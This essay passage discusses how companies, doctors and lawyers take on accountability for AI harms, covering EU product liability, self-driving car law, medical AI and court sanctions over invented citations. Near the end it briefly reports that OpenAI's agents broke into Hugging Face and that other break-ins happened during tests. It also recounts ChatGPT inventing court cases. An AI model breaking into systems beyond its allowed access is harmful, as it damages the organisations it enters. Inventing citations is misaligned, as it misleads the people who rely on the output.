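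The rules also exempt defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The harm from such defects is close to what philosophers have in mind when they discuss responsibility gaps, and countries can choose who bears it. According to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026), Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several other countries plan to keep the exemption, while Finland's draft leaves it out. If Finland passes its draft, a Finnish patient could get compensation for an undiscoverable defect when a German patient could not. By that update, only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their national laws, although every member state must do so by 9 December.

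Manufacturers do not volunteer for accountability. They come closest to accepting it under a rule that treats a company as the manufacturer if it puts its own name on someone else's product. By doing so, the company tells buyers to hold it accountable, even if it has never seen the code.

### Cars that drive themselves

Some carmakers have voluntarily promised to accept liability for their automated systems. In 2015 Håkan Samuelsson, then the head of Volvo, promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Volvo had no such car on sale, so the promise carried little immediate risk. Mercedes-Benz later made a similar commitment about Drive Pilot, which could drive some of its cars on certain motorways in heavy traffic. Drivers could look away from the road but had to take over within about ten seconds if prompted. In 2025 the Chinese carmaker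 BYD said it would cover losses in China from its automated parking, and that customers could bring their claims to the company rather than to their insurers.

These promises differ in what they cover. BYD offered to pay for the damage, much like a guarantee. Mercedes accepted responsibility for its system, so it could still argue that the system worked and the person was too slow to take over. Each company also decided where its feature would operate. Parking is slow and a scratched door is easy to repair, so BYD took on a risk it could estimate and afford.

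Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that wants the government to authorise a car as self-driving must agree to be responsible for how it drives. The company accepts this responsibility voluntarily and in advance, and must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. The person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, but she must still insure it and take over if it gives her proper warning.

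The Act therefore tries to remove the role that Rafaela Vasquez had in the Uber test car, in which a person has little to do for hours but is to blame if she stops paying attention. Under the Act, the person in the driver's seat either has to watch the road and is responsible for the driving, or has neither duty. To keep the two roles distinct, the Act also makes it an offence to market a car as self-driving if the government has not authorised it. A safety driver in a test car would still have to watch the road and be responsible for the driving.

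Under an earlier act, from 2018, someone who steps into the road and is hit by a self-driving car does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The car's insurer pays, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The government-authorised company does not face a charge of dangerous driving, but it can be fined or lose its authorisation. It commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information, and a more serious crime if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The law therefore reserves criminal punishment for fault, in this case dishonesty, and does not extend it to every death.

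The company cannot check each turn of the wheel before the car makes it, but unlike the person in the driving seat, it can test the system beforehand, collect data from every car on the road and send out corrections. The Act requires safety principles under which these cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Those principles were still a draft in September 2026. The industry body ITS UK called them a strong and sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

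A company that agrees to be responsible will still need the local transport authority's consent to run a driverless taxi service in London. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses what that consent should depend on, including danger to other road users, access for disabled passengers and what the cars do when they meet an ambulance.

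### Doctors, and companies that stand in for them

Much older rules apply to a doctor who uses AI. She owes her patient the same duty of care as when she uses a thermometer, and her employer or insurer usually pays if she breaches it. She must answer to the patient even if she was not negligent, and a professional body can discipline her for misconduct.

In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, published guidance on doctors' use of AI. Under this guidance, a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. She should be ready to explain why she followed a recommendation, and to document her reasons if she departs from one. If she follows a recommendation without a reason of her own, she may have fallen below the standard of care even if the patient does well.

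The doctor can reasonably accept this accountability in advance, because she only has to explain her own decision. But the advice assumes that she chose to use the AI. A doctor whose hospital has built an overdose score into its records system will see the score whether she wants it or not, and may have to justify ignoring it.

American law also depends on whether the doctor can check the software's advice. A 2016 statute exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software. The law then largely leaves the matter to her judgement. Otherwise, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have to examine the software first, which seems to be the case for software that gives a score without reasons.

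Other systems make decisions without a doctor. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which photographs the eyes of people with diabetes and decides whether they need to see a specialist about retinal damage. It works in ordinary clinics, where the staff are usually not trained to read such photographs, so having them sign for the result would be pointless. Its inventor, Michael Abràmoff, argued that the company should be liable for what its system does, and the company took out malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association adopted the same principle in 2019, reasoning that the developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage the liability.

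When a company accepts liability, it usually agrees to be the right party to sue. It does not usually promise to pay everyone its system harms, which would be far more expensive. In the trial behind the FDA's decision, the system caught about 87% of the patients who had the disease. If a clinic tests 1,000 people with diabetes and 200 of them have the disease, the system will miss about 26. Some of those patients may lose part of their sight because nobody treated them in time, but the company would not necessarily pay all of them. It could reply that the system performed as promised and that human doctors miss cases too.

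A similar change has begun in prescribing. In January 2026, Utah allowed the company Doctronic to let its AI renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor's approval. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. After that, the arrangement relies on the AI's record and on the malpractice insurance the company took out for it. The AI was not allowed to renew painkillers, so nobody in the overdose example could have used it.

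### Lawyers who sign for invented cases

In 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a document citing six court decisions that did not exist. One lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had got them from ChatGPT and had asked it whether one of them was real. Another, Peter LoDuca, signed the document without reading any of the cases. The judge, Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the real judges whose names were on the invented decisions.

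Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but the lawyers had neglected a duty that predates AI. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each document she files. Her signature certifies that, as far as she knows after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis. If the certification is false because she did not inquire, the court can punish her.

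The signature is voluntary in the sense that she can refuse to sign until she is satisfied. She signs before anyone relies on the document, and she can check a case by looking it up, without understanding how the AI found it. If a brief cites 20 decisions and each takes five minutes to find and skim, checking them takes less than two hours.

English courts take the same view. In June 2025 the High Court dealt with two such matters together. In one, a solicitor had filed a document with 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist, relying on his client's research. The court referred him to his regulator and warned that lawyers who cite nonexistent cases risk contempt proceedings. Responsibility also extends beyond the person who signs, since the court said that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to prevent such filings.

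Other courts have differed over whether to sanction law firms or individual lawyers. Rule 11 normally makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' breaches. In a 2025 dispute with the insurer State Farm in California, a court-appointed official ordered two firms to pay about $31,000 after one passed on AI-generated research that neither checked, but he chose not to punish the individual lawyers. In Alabama that summer, a federal judge who thought fines were not working removed three lawyers from a case and reprimanded them publicly, but did not sanction their firm.

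By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred decisions worldwide about court documents containing material invented by AI. This figure does not show that punishment has no effect, because courts receive a vast number of documents and nobody knows how many lawyers checked their citations for fear of a fine. But the lawyers in these cases had a clear duty to check and an easy way to do it, and they risked their careers by not checking. A doctor with a heavier caseload and no way to check an AI recommendation is unlikely to do better because she has signed off on it.

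### Certifying a check, or naming who pays

| Who | What they take on | When and how | Can they check the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer under the AI Act | The job of oversight; the Act itself imposes no liability on them | Beforehand; the employer assigns it | In part; the system must be designed to make oversight possible |
| Manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive | Compensation for injury and some other damage from defects | The law imposes it on the manufacturer, including a company that puts its own name on the product | They can test the system, but not approve each output |
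| Company behind an authorised self-driving car in the UK | Safety duties and regulatory penalties; the car's insurer compensates victims first | Beforehand, by applying | They can test and monitor the system, but not approve each manoeuvre |
| Doctor using AI | Answering to the patient; compensation if negligent | Beforehand, by practising and, in theory, by choosing to use the AI | It depends on the system |
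| Maker of an autonomous diagnostic system | Compensation if the system fails | Beforehand, and partly by choice | They can test the system, but not approve each diagnosis |
| Lawyer signing a court document | A statement that they made a reasonable inquiry; punishment if they did not | Beforehand, by signing | Yes |

By signing, the lawyer states that she has made a reasonable inquiry. If she has not, she deserves blame for the false statement, and it is fair to punish her. The objection that nobody becomes blameworthy just by agreeing to take the blame does not apply here. If she had looked up every case in a respected database that itself contained a forgery, her statement would have been true and the court should not punish her.

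A carmaker can promise to pay for crashes without claiming that it approved the particular turn that caused one. The promise works like a debt, which anyone can take on for any reason, and nobody has to think worse of the company for paying. Such a promise can be sensible when checking each output is impossible, and the carmaker's failure to observe the situation that led to a crash is no reason to refuse it.

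Problems arise when a document looks like the first kind, such as the lawyer's certificate, but works like the second. Suppose a hospital makes its doctors tick a box next to each overdose score that reads "I have reviewed this recommendation and accept responsibility for it." If the score comes without any grounds, a doctor cannot review them, so by ticking the box she says something untrue, or at least empty. If a patient sues, the hospital's lawyers will still produce the ticked box as evidence that she checked.

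The hospital could use two statements instead. In the first, the doctor would record what she did, for instance that she examined the patient, read his history and knew of no reason to distrust the score for someone like him. In the second, the hospital or the software company would promise to compensate patients harmed by the score. The doctor could then be at fault for a false record or for leaving out a check she could have made, but nobody would expect her to vouch for the software's inner workings.

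How much a person can check also varies within each field. A lawyer can find out in a minute that a case does not exist, but she has to read a real case to discover that an AI has misstated the judge's decision. A radiologist can look again at a scan. A personnel manager can reread one application but cannot reread 800 in an afternoon. When an employer leaves no time for checking, a certificate only identifies who will be held liable, whatever its wording. The AI Act's requirement that overseers have "the necessary support" could help if regulators decide that support includes time.

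### Can a company's acceptance replace a person's?

A company can usually pay for harm more easily than a person can, because it has more money, can buy insurance and can raise its prices to cover the cost. It may also be better at preventing harm. If BYD pays for every scratched door, it has a reason to improve the parking software in all its cars at once, whereas a driver who pays for one scratch can only park more carefully.

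The incentive depends on the company paying for most of the harm it causes, but companies tend to accept liability voluntarily for the harm that costs them least. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the EU's new directive with JPMorgan's terms for an AI agent, which leave any losses to the client. A bank can see that an agent with access to someone's money might lose a great deal of it. Where companies have the most to fear from liability, the law will probably have to impose it, as the directive does for injuries. Some companies may even ask for this, because a rule that also binds their competitors costs them less than a promise they make alone. Stanciuc writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

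Several of the recent break-ins happened during tests, before the models had been sold. This is a problem for product liability, which applies only once a product reaches the market or goes into use. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that such incidents have intensified the debate about who is responsible for harm before a system's release. The product liability directive also compensates only individuals, and most of the organisations whose systems the models entered are companies.

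When a company accepts liability, it spares someone else unfair blame. A doctor who orders an eye test she cannot interpret should not have to defend its result, and a passenger who was reading a book when the car's system allowed it should not stand trial. The company can still be at fault, and its acceptance of liability should not protect an engineer who hid a known defect.

However, a victim may want more than money. A company can owe an answer, and Article 86 is based on the assumption that it does, but a person has to give it. If the patient writes to the software company and receives a cheque and a form forbidding him to discuss the matter, he has a settlement but still does not know why his doctor refused him the drug. A letter from the press office would not meet Kiener's requirement of involvement either, so the company would have to send someone who worked on the software or decided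 to sell it.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors who investigate why crashes happen without assigning blame. The inspectors could tell a victim's family more than any one engineer could, and engineers may speak more freely to someone who is not trying to convict them. But as outsiders, the inspectors could not apologise for the crash.

Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, but the public explanation of the crash came from the National Transportation Safety Board twenty months later.
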